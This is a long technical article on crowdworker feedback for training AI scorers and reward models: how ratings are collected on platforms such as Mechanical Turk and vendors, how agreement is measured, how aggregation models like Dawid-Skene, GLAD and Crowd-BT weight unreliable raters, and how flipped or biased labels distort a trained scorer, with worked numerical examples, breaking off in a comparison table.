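# Quality Control of Crowdworker Feedback and Its Effect on Models Trained on Human Ratings

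## How crowd ratings become training data

Many AI systems learn what a good output looks like from people's judgements. A developer gathers several answers to the same question, pays people to grade or compare them, and trains a model to predict their judgements. Many of these people are crowdworkers, who rate, compare or write texts online, usually for a fee per task or per hour. Some of their judgements are careless, biased, machine-generated or deliberately false, and a model trained on them can learn these faults. Quality control means finding unreliable judgements and then removing them, correcting them or giving them less weight.

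Tasks reach crowdworkers by several routes, including open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon ran from 2005 to 2026. Clients, called "requesters", posted small tasks with a price and chose how many workers should answer each one. Any registered worker who met the requester's conditions could take a task. Amazon told workers that requesters would decide within 30 days whether to approve the work and pay for it.

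In other cases, an intermediary recruits the workers. Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, distinguishes outsourcing firms such as Sama, which employed people on office shifts in Nairobi, from platforms such as Outlier, which hire independent contractors and pay them by the task. Workers often have little idea whose model they are helping to train. According to Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, platforms advertise projects under nicknames, and workers commonly have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

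### From the worker's screen to a trained scorer

Suppose a worker sees the question "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" and two answers from a language model. Answer A reads, "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go around Earth, about 27 days, so the same side always faces us." Answer B reads, "Long ago Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until one turn took as long as one orbit. The far side therefore never gets any sunlight." B's first sentence gives a cause that A leaves out, but its second sentence is false, since the far side gets about as much sunlight as the near side.

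The client can ask for ratings, preference pairs or free-text comments. A rating grades one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and this worker might give A a 4 and B a 2. Ratings carry some information about absolute quality, but one worker's 4 may be another's 3. A preference pair records only that the worker preferred A to B. This avoids the problem of personal scales, but it doesn't show whether both answers were bad or how strong the preference was. A free-text comment ("last sentence is wrong, the far side does get sunlight") gives the reason for a judgment. Comments take longer to write, and a person or a program has to interpret them before they can affect a score. The client can easily convert ratings into preference pairs (4 beats 2) but can't recover the ratings from the pairs.

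From many such records the developer trains a scorer, a model that takes in a question and an answer and puts out a number. With ratings, training can simply push that number towards the grades that workers gave. Preference pairs contain no grades, so the developer needs a rule that links two scores to a choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

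P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference, s(A) − s(B). It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. If s(A) is 1.5 and s(B) is 0.7, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a worker prefers A is about 0.69. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

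Training adjusts the scorer so that the choices in the data become more probable. The standard loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to it. In this example, the loss is about 0.37 if the worker chose A and about 1.17 if the worker chose B. Each label shifts the score difference toward the worker's choice, in proportion to the probability that the scorer gave to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.31 for a vote for A and 0.69 for a vote for B, so a label that contradicts the scorer has more than twice the effect of one that confirms it. With 69 votes for A and 31 for B, the effects cancel, so a score difference of 0.8 represents a 69-to-31 vote.

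Developers use the finished scorer in three main ways. One is as a reranker, which reorders another system's candidate answers. For example, the system writes eight answers about the Moon, the scorer grades each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest grade. A filter works similarly but removes answers that score below a cut-off. Reranking does not change the answering system, so the most harm a bad reranker can do is show the user the worst of the eight answers.

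The second use is in explanation generators, models that write a free-text reason why an answer is right or wrong. A developer can have the generator write several reasons why B is faulty and use a scorer to select one. The developer can also train the generator itself on workers' comments or on reasons that workers graded highly.

The third use is as a reward model. A language model, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the workers' labels overrated long, confident answers, the policy's answers are liable to become longer and more confident over many rounds of training, even on questions no worker saw. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, but they still depend on the labels.

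### One label, six possible causes

Suppose a worker marks B as the better answer, although the client's instructions put accuracy first. The label looks wrong, and the table lists six possible explanations for it.

| Cause | In the Moon task | Evidence that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error: a rating that the same rater would withdraw on careful reflection, or that contradicts a checkable fact | The worker skimmed and missed the false sentence | The worker changes the vote after a second look |
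| Disagreement: different ratings from careful raters who hold different views or standards | The worker saw the false sentence and still values the causal account more | The worker repeats the vote and gives a reason |
| Random noise: wrong labels whose probability does not depend on the content | The worker's finger slipped | Wrong labels turn up equally often on every kind of content |
| Systematic noise: wrong labels whose probability depends on the content | The worker leans towards answers that sound more learned | Wrong labels cluster where the worse answer sounds more learned |
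| Spammer: a rater whose answers carry no information about the item | The worker clicks at random to collect the fee | The worker's answers to other tasks are no better than chance |
| Malicious rater: one who gives false answers in order to change the result | The worker knows that A is better and wants the model to learn the falsehood | Possibly none, if the worker lies on this topic alone |

The categories overlap. Error and disagreement concern what a sincere rater meant, random and systematic noise are patterns across many labels, and "spammer" and "malicious rater" describe people. For example, a worker who skims an answer and is swayed by its scholarly tone makes an error, and many such errors produce systematic noise.

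In all six cases the training file contains the same entry, "B preferred". Collecting more votes on the same pair does not show which case applies either. If 100 workers judge the pair and 69 choose A, it could be that 38 careful workers all chose A while the other 62 clicked at random and split evenly. It could also be that all 100 worked carefully and 31 of them cared more about the cause than about the stray falsehood. Bradley-Terry training produces the same score difference, 0.8, in both situations. In the first, the developer should discard the 62 random votes, which would greatly increase A's score lead. In the second, discarding any vote would remove a real opinion.

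Separating the two requires evidence from outside the pair. The developer can look at the same workers' answers on other items, ask them the same question again, or ask for a written reason. The developer can also test raters by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers. Gold questions catch random clicking fairly well but do little against a malicious rater who answers them correctly and lies elsewhere.

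### Measuring agreement

The most common summary of label quality is how often raters agree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two workers each judge the same 100 preference pairs:

| | Second worker: A | Second worker: B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First worker: A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First worker: B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

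They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, a raw agreement of 0.75. Some of that would happen by luck. The first worker chooses A 60% of the time and the second 55%, so if their choices had nothing to do with each other they would still both say A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both say B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.51. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two workers covered:

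kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. Two workers who each mark 90% of answers "acceptable" without reading them will agree on about 82% of items (0.81 + 0.01). Their kappa is 0, even though their raw agreement is higher than the 75% in the table.

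Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, items that some raters skipped, and graded scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected after shuffling all the labels together. On a five-point scale, it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller mismatch than a 1 and a 5. For the table above, alpha is also 0.49.

Neither coefficient measures correctness. Two workers who both favour the longer answer will often agree, even when that answer is worse. A low value can come from spammers or from careful workers with different standards, so a published agreement figure alone is weak evidence of how much of a dataset is bad.

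### From open marketplaces to vetted contractors

How much a developer can learn about a rater depends on how the work is organised, which has changed over time. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reports that Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to label product data for its own shop. At its peak, the article says, the service had more than 500,000 workers, and tasks typically paid a few cents each.

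Requesters' power to refuse payment served as quality control on Mechanical Turk, but workers describe it as crude. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of finished work, account suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on workers for sharing an internet address with someone in their household. In *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (In These Times), Krista Pawloski, who began tagging photographs on the platform in 2008, recalls that pseudonymous requesters could deny that a worker had done a job and keep the money without consequence. Both were organisers of Turkopticon, a worker-led group that rates requesters, so they write as advocates. Pawloski says the group helped over 1,000 workers with mistaken suspensions. If she is right, rejected tasks and suspended accounts were noisy signs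 of a bad rater.

Amazon Mechanical Turk closed in stages in 2026. It stopped taking new customers on 30 July, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported. On 25 August news broke that the marketplace would shut on 30 September, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that it closed permanently on that date. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished tasks, and any left undecided counted as approved. Amazon's cloud labelling tools, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to the same workforce. The Decoder's article also mentions a 2023 study in which many crowdworkers were using language models for their tasks.

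By then, AI laboratories had largely turned to specialised vendors. According to The Decoder, these include Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply vetted experts for difficult cases and quality judgements. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor, a competitor, places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, announced $750 million in new investment at a $20 billion valuation.

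Mercor interviews applicants by video using an AI avatar and claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*. The contractors write prompts, check a model's reasoning and grade its outputs. Pay varies widely with credentials and country. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by the researcher Julián Posada, who found Outlier advertising up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

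Vetting screens raters but has less influence on the conditions they work under. One contractor told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, suggests that her case is not isolated. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The sample is small, a union and an advocacy group collected it, and its median wage of $15 an hour is far below Outlier's top rate for doctors, so it may not describe the best-paid experts. Still, a physicist who is rushed can also miss the error in the sentence about the sunless far side. Much of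 the published research on crowdworkers recruited its subjects on Mechanical Turk, so it is uncertain how far its error rates apply to vetted contractors.

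## Theory of combining ratings from unreliable workers

Clients often pay several workers to judge the same item, because any one of them may be wrong. The clients then need a rule for combining the votes into a single label. Most of the theory deals with questions with two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, such as "Does this text contain a false statement?"

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to take the answer with the most votes. Suppose three workers judge an item independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

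0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

By majority vote, three workers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct label 89.6% of the time, and five do so 94.2% of the time. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) derives the general formula and shows how strongly the gain depends on the workers' individual accuracy. Three workers at 60% reach only 64.8%. At 50%, extra votes add nothing, and below 50% they make the result worse. Three workers at 40% are right 35.2% of the time, and eleven only 24.7%. A crowd can fall below 50% on particular items even if its members are good on average. If most people believe that the far side of the Moon is always dark, asking more of them makes the wrong label more likely to win.

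Majority vote also ignores differences between workers. If one worker is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 81.6% of the time, so the client would do better to use only the first worker's vote. But discarding the other votes is wasteful, since a vote from a worker with 60% accuracy still carries some information.

### Weighting workers by accuracy

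The best weights follow from a short calculation. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone votes. A worker with accuracy p votes "yes" with probability p if the truth is "yes", and with probability 1 − p if the truth is "no". A "yes" from this worker therefore multiplies the odds of "yes" by p / (1 − p), and a "no" divides the odds by the same amount. If the workers' errors are independent, the factors from different workers simply multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

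log-odds of "yes" = (sum of w over workers who voted "yes") − (sum of w over workers who voted "no"), where w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The client picks "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. This always selects the more probable answer, so no other rule applied to the same votes makes fewer errors on average. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

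A worker who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of ln(19) = 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets ln(1.5) = 0.41. If the 95% worker votes "yes" and two 60% workers vote "no", "yes" wins by 2.94 to 0.81 and has about an 89% probability of being correct. It would take eight 60% workers to outvote the 95% worker.

Berend and Kontorovich also show that the probability of the group producing a wrong label shrinks roughly exponentially as the sum of (p − ½) × w across workers grows. The worker at 95% adds 1.32 to this sum and a worker at 60% adds 0.04, so by this measure one strong worker counts as much as about 33 weak ones.

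All of this assumes the client knows p. If the client estimates it from a handful of answers, the formula can give badly wrong weights. A worker who got five out of five right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. One cautious alternative that Berend and Kontorovich analyse uses the estimated accuracy minus ½ as the weight. This weight is always finite, but it can't give a single excellent worker as much influence as the log-odds rule does. Another common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which turns five out of five into six out of seven and gives a weight of 1.79.

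### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the answers

Gold questions can be used to estimate workers' accuracy, but somebody has to write and check them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate accuracy without them. The paper addresses a medical problem in which several observers record the same facts about a patient and sometimes contradict each other, and the true answer is unavailable.

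Their model gives each worker a table of error rates, with one row for each possible true label. For yes/no questions the table needs only two numbers, which are how often the worker says "yes" when the true answer is "yes" and how often the worker says "yes" when it is "no". The client knows neither the tables nor the true labels, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates both. It starts with a rough guess at the labels and fills in the tables by counting as if that guess were correct. It then uses the tables to recalculate the labels, as in the previous section, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

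In one example round, Ada, Ben and Cleo judge whether each of five texts contains a false statement, and Cleo always clicks "yes". The starting guess for each text is its share of "yes" votes.

| Text | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Starting probability of "yes" | After one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.17 |
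| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The starting probabilities add up to 3.33 texts that are truly "yes" and 1.67 that are truly "no", so two thirds of the texts count as "yes". Ada said "yes" to texts 1, 2 and 5, which together hold 2.67 of the 3.33, so her rate of "yes" on true "yes" texts is 0.80. The same three texts hold 0.33 of the 1.67, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.20. The same counting for all three workers gives:

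| | Rate of "yes" when the truth is "yes" | Rate of "yes" when the truth is "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Cleo | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Next, the algorithm recalculates the labels. On text 3, Ada and Ben said "no" and Cleo said "yes":

- If the truth is "yes": 0.67 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.053
- If the truth is "no": 0.33 × 0.80 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 0.267

The new probability of "yes" is 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.267) = 0.17, half of what it was. Cleo's factor is 1.00 on both lines, so her vote cancels out. The algorithm has identified her as a spammer without using any known answers.

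A single accuracy figure would not have done this as reliably. If nine in ten texts contained a false statement, Cleo would be right 90% of the time and her vote would get a weight of 2.20. The two rates in her table would still be equal, so using them would still cancel her vote.

The votes don't determine the answer for text 5. Cleo's vote carries no information, Ada and Ben disagree, and their records otherwise mirror each other, so every value between 0 and 1 fits the votes equally well. If the algorithm keeps running, text 5 ends up at about 0.83 only because Cleo's "yes" counted in the starting guess. Such exact ties become rare with more workers and texts, but the result can still depend on the starting guess. As *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) points out, EM finds only a locally best solution, so a poor start can lead to a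 poor result.

Ben's false-alarm rate of exactly zero is another warning sign. It rests on fewer than two texts' worth of evidence, yet it means that one "yes" from Ben would fix any text's label as "yes". *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the full model often overfits small datasets in this way. On a five-point scale, each worker's table has 20 free numbers, a lot to estimate for someone who rated 30 answers. The usual remedy is a simpler version with a single accuracy per worker, but it lacks the table that made it possible to spot Cleo.

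### Difficulty, spamming and preference pairs

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped that assumption. In their model, GLAD, the worker has an ability α, the item has an easiness β, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × β))

The log-odds of a correct answer are α × β, so the best weight for a vote now depends on the item as well as the worker. A worker with ability α = 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with β = 1.5 and 60% of the time on one with β = 0.2. An error on an easy item also counts more against a worker than an error on a hard one.

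In a simulation with 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD mislabelled 4.5%, against 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper's stated ratio of 25 good workers to each bad one must be a mistake. Good workers were right 95% of the time even on hard images, so with about 48 of them among 50 workers, the majority would almost never have been wrong. With the ratio reversed, majority vote should fail on about a tenth of the images, close to the reported figure. The simulated crowd therefore consisted of weak workers and a couple of experts, the situation in which weighting helps most.

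Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD on labels from real workers. Twenty people on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts supplied the reference labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of the photographs and majority vote matched them on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "not real" every time would have matched them on 64%.

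MACE, from Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, is aimed at workers who pick labels carelessly to earn more per hour. For each item, the model assumes that a worker either reports the true label, with a probability t that measures trustworthiness, or ignores the item and draws from a personal habit:

P(worker gives label k | true label c) = t × [1 if k = c, otherwise 0] + (1 − t) × (worker's habitual rate of k)

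Cleo would have t = 0 and a habit of always answering "yes". This approach uses fewer numbers than a full table of error rates, and t directly measures how much the client can trust each worker.

None of these models handles preference pairs well, because they estimate each pair's label separately. If workers prefer A to B and B to C, that is evidence about A and C too. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built worker quality into the Bradley-Terry model instead. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each worker a number η between 0 and 1:

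P(worker prefers A to B) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

The two probabilities on the right come from the standard Bradley-Terry formula. A worker with η = 1 follows it exactly, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. For the two Moon answers, a worker with η = 0.9 chooses A 65% of the time instead of 69%.

Training then estimates the scores and the workers' η values together, which changes how much a surprising vote affects the scores. This effect can be measured by the size of the gradient of the vote's log-likelihood with respect to the score difference. When A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, a vote for B from a worker with η = 0.9 has a gradient of 0.49, compared with 0.69 under plain Bradley-Terry. When the difference is 4, the gradient is 0.98 under the plain model but only 0.12 under Crowd-BT, because worker error is then the more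 likely explanation for the vote. Votes from a worker with η = 0.5 have no effect on the scores.

Items that appear in very few comparisons can get extreme scores. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which pulls all the scores towards a common centre. Researchers have since proposed many refinements, but Crowd-BT is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

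### Reversed raters

A worker who is wrong 95% of the time is as useful as one who is right 95% of the time, if the client knows the error rate. The log-odds weight is ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94, so a "yes" from this worker counts as strong evidence for "no". Someone who reads a scale upside down, for example, will produce nearly perfect reversed labels. When Whitehill and colleagues added simulated workers who tended to give the opposite of the true label, GLAD assigned them negative ability and reversed their votes, while the accuracy of majority vote fell steeply. MACE can at best ignore a reversed worker, because its formula never makes a "yes" more likely when the truth is "no" than when it is "yes".

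Reversing the votes of workers who are usually wrong only works while those workers are in the minority. If every true label flips and every worker's accuracy p becomes 1 − p, the votes are exactly as probable as before, so the votes alone can't show which set of labels is correct. In practice, researchers choose between the two by starting from the majority vote or by explicitly assuming that most workers are better than chance, as in GLAD.

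A malicious rater who lies selectively can avoid a negative weight. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that in Dawid-Skene a worker's behaviour is constant and depends on the item only through its true label. If a malicious rater answers truthfully except on one topic that makes up 2% of the items, their overall accuracy is 98%, and all their answers, including the lies, get a weight of 3.89.

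### Copied answers

The most important assumption is that workers' errors are independent, because the factors p / (1 − p) can be multiplied only under that condition. When errors coincide, the models overestimate accuracy because they infer it from agreement, so workers who copy from the same source appear to be experts.

Suppose seven workers label yes/no items. Four work independently and are right 80% of the time. The other three paste in the answer of the same language model, which is right 70% of the time. Majority vote gives the correct label on 82% of items. One round of Dawid-Skene, in the version with a single accuracy per worker, is then run starting from these majority labels. Because the three copied votes are always identical, they match the majority on 88% of items, while each careful worker matches it on only 74%. Each copier therefore gets a weight of 1.96 and each careful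 worker 1.07. The three copiers have a combined weight of 5.87 and the four careful workers 4.27, so the language model's answer always determines the label. The weighting lowers accuracy from 82% to 70%, far below the 89.6% that a majority vote among any three of the careful workers would have reached.

This can also happen without a conspiracy, when workers share a misconception or bias. A method that looks only at the votes probably can't distinguish a shared error from shared knowledge. Counting effective votes is one way to measure the damage. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation r, averaging their votes reduces the noise about as much as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models was worth about two independent judges. By this formula, an average correlation of 0.44 would produce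 that result.

A client who suspects that workers are copying from a particular source can correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by how well their answers agree with those of their peers. Its method conditions the score on an outside source, such as a language model's own answer to the task. If two workers both paste that answer, their agreement does not raise their scores, because the source already explains it. To use this method, the client needs a fair idea of what the workers copied.

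### Real disagreement

All the models so far assume that each item has one true label or, in the case of Crowd-BT, one true ranking. When careful workers hold different standards, this assumption makes those in the minority look unreliable. Suppose 60 workers put accuracy first, 40 put depth of explanation first, and the two standards lead to opposite choices on half of all pairs. The majority label always matches the choice of the 60. The 40 match it on only half of the pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 50% and their weight is 0, the same as for people who click at random. The model also assigns near certainty to the majority label on pairs where 40% of the workers carefully chose the other answer.

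GLAD can attribute a split vote to a hard item instead of to bad workers, but it still returns one label. The alternative is to keep the split. A scorer can learn from a label of "60% A, 40% B" almost as easily as from "A". Keeping the split can help even when only one answer is true. Sheng and colleagues compared majority labels with weighted copies that preserved every vote. The copies usually gave more accurate models when workers were right 60% of the time, but had no advantage when workers were right 80% of the time.

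### Another label or a new item?

With a fixed budget, each extra label on an old item means one fewer new item. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) takes a bound from learning theory that gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the number of training items needed grows with 1 / (1 − 2e)². With single labels from workers who are 80% accurate, that factor is 2.78. A majority vote of three labels per item lowers the error rate to 10.4% and the factor to 1.59, so tripling the labels reduces the number of items needed by a factor of only 1.74. New items are the better purchase if they are free, but three labels per item are better if getting an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once.

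Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling existing items with labelling new ones on 12 datasets, hiding the true labels and adding artificial errors. When an item cost three times as much as a label and workers were right 60% of the time, five votes per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. When items were free, the results depended on the initial number of items and the workers' accuracy. On a dataset about mushrooms, relabelling worked better with 100 items and 60% accuracy, but new items worked better with 50 items and 80% accuracy, because 50 mushrooms are too few to learn from even with accurate labels.

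Lin and colleagues were less favourable to relabelling. When items were free and workers were 55% accurate, it helped on only 5 of 12 datasets. Simulations suggested that relabelling helps flexible models such as decision trees, which Sheng and colleagues had used throughout, because these can memorise individual wrong labels. Simpler models such as logistic regression did better with more items. With workers who were 75% accurate, relabelling gave better results until the client had bought about 60,000 labels, after which single labels did better. These results come from small classifiers and random errors, so they are a weak guide to a reward model built on a large neural network. The cost argument applies more readily, since a new preference pair often needs only two machine-written answers, which are cheap compared with an expert's time. Lin and colleagues consider relabelling clearly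 necessary for test data, where mistakes distort the measurement itself.

Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the items with the most evenly split votes did worse in the long run than treating all items alike. If workers are right 60% of the time, a 600-to-400 split leaves practically no doubt about the answer, whereas three unanimous votes still leave a 23% chance of error. A client who relabels the most evenly split items would keep buying labels for the first item and never return to the second. Sheng and colleagues' better method combined two estimates of doubt, one from the number and balance of an item's votes and one from the predictions of models trained on the rest of the data. With workers at 60%, it raised the average accuracy of the trained models from 73.7% to 79.5% for the same number of labels.

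## Theory of what wrong labels do to a trained scorer

Aggregation removes some wrong labels, but others stay in the training data. Their effect on a scorer depends more on which pairs are mislabeled than on how many.

### Random flips

Suppose careful workers would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and some accident then reverses a share e of all labels, whatever the answers contain. The file records "A preferred" when a worker preferred A and the label survived, or when a worker preferred B and the label flipped:

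observed share for A = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. A scorer with plenty of data reproduces the observed share, so its Bradley-Terry score gap falls from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. A still comes out ahead. Subtracting ½ from both sides of the formula shows why:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

Flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the majority's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 when e = 0.2. The majority reverses only if more than half of the labels flip.

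The smaller lead is harder to detect. Chance variation in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead 0.6 times as large takes 1 / 0.6² = 2.8 times as many labels to detect equally reliably. Lin and colleagues used this factor, 1 / (1 − 2e)², for yes/no labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives it for preference training, as part of an upper bound on the number of pairs needed.

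Estimating the score gap between two responses equally well takes 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are flipped, 6.3 times as many at 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, although it counts ambiguous labels as well as incorrect ones. These factors are too low for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred. If that response would win 90% of votes without flips, those votes vary little, and flipping 20% of them raises the number of labels needed by a factor of 5.9 instead of 2.8.

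A scorer is more likely to get the order of two answers wrong if workers never compare them directly. If 20% of labels are flipped, the better answer's observed share of wins can be at most 0.8, which limits the recorded gap to 1.39, and large gaps shrink more than small ones. Suppose answer W is truly 4.50 points better than Z, and workers compare the two directly, which gives a recorded gap of 1.35. X is truly 2.20 better than Y, and Y is 2.20 better than Z. Each of those gaps shrinks to 1.05, so X ends up 2.09 above Z. The scorer therefore ranks X well above W, although W is truly better by 0.10.

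### Flips that follow the content

Now suppose workers prefer long answers. They flip the label on 60% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better and label all other pairs correctly. If the shorter answer is better in a third of the pairs, the overall flip rate is again 20%.

For the affected pairs, p = 0.9 appears in the labels as (1 − 1.2) × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.42. The score gap is −0.32, so the scorer learns the reverse order. Collecting more labels makes this worse, because each label favours the better answer less than half the time. With 101 labels per pair, the majority favours the better answer only about 5% of the time, compared with almost 100% if the flips were random at the same overall rate.

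A milder bias can do similar damage, because a scorer generalises. Suppose workers flip only 40% of the pairs in which the better answer is short, and p is 0.9 everywhere. The observed share of labels favouring the better answer is then 0.58 for those pairs and 0.90 for the others, so most labels are right in both groups. A scorer that adds a fixed length bonus to a measure of quality can fit both shares exactly. To do so, it shrinks quality gaps to 57% of their true size and gives long answers a bonus of 0.94. Between two equally good answers, it predicts that workers will choose the longer one 72% of the time. If the short answer is only slightly better, with p = 0.7, the bonus exceeds the quality gap and the scorer ranks the longer answer higher.

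Some biases are easier to neutralise. Suppose a worker flips the labels on 40% of the pairs in which the better answer is on the right of the screen and on none of the others. If the client shuffles the positions, this acts like random noise at a rate of 20%. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a general version of this result for errors that depend on which position holds the better answer. They suggest that their noise model also covers an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality, but this seems too broad a claim. Such an annotator mislabels 100% of the pairs that GPT-3.5 should win, while their assumptions set a limit of 50%, and shuffling does not help if the annotator recognises GPT-4's style.

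### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the developer knows e, a change to the training loss can undo random flips. Write L(A) for the ordinary loss when the label is A, and L(B) for the loss when it is B. The aim is to find new losses, M(A) and M(B), that equal the clean losses on average after the flips:

(1 − e) × M(A) + e × M(B) = L(A)

e × M(A) + (1 − e) × M(B) = L(B)

Solving the two equations gives

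M(A) = [(1 − e) × L(A) − e × L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

and M(B) is the same with A and B exchanged. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved this result for classification with two labels, in a more general form that allows each label its own flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model, and called the result robust DPO. The same formula works for training a reward model.

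With e = 0.2, the corrected loss for a label of A is 1.33 × L(A) − 0.33 × L(B). Each label pushes the score gap towards its own answer. Without the correction, the strength of the push equals the scorer's probability for the opposite choice, and the correction adds e / (1 − 2e) = 0.33. At the true gap of 2.20, a label for A pushes with strength 0.10 + 0.33 = 0.43 and a label for B with strength 0.90 + 0.33 = 1.23. Out of 100 labels, 74 favour A and 26 favour B, and 74 × 0.43 and 26 × 1.23 are both about 32. The pushes cancel, so the scorer settles at the true gap.

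Label smoothing is a common alternative that uses a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus sign:

smoothed loss for a label of A = (1 − e) × L(A) + e × L(B)

With e = 0.2, label smoothing treats each label as an 80-to-20 vote. This repeats the effect of the flips rather than removing it. The observed share of 0.74 becomes 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 = 0.64, and the score gap shrinks from 1.05 to 0.59.

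Forward correction changes the prediction instead of the labels. It replaces the scorer's probability P that workers prefer A with (1 − 2e) × P + e, and the ordinary loss then compares that value with the label. This is the Crowd-BT formula with η = 1 − e for every worker. The table compares the methods for a true gap of 2.20 and a flip rate of 20%.

| Method | Loss for a label of A | Gap learned from many labels | Gap if the scorer memorises one label |
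| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | L(A) | 1.05 | Grows without limit |
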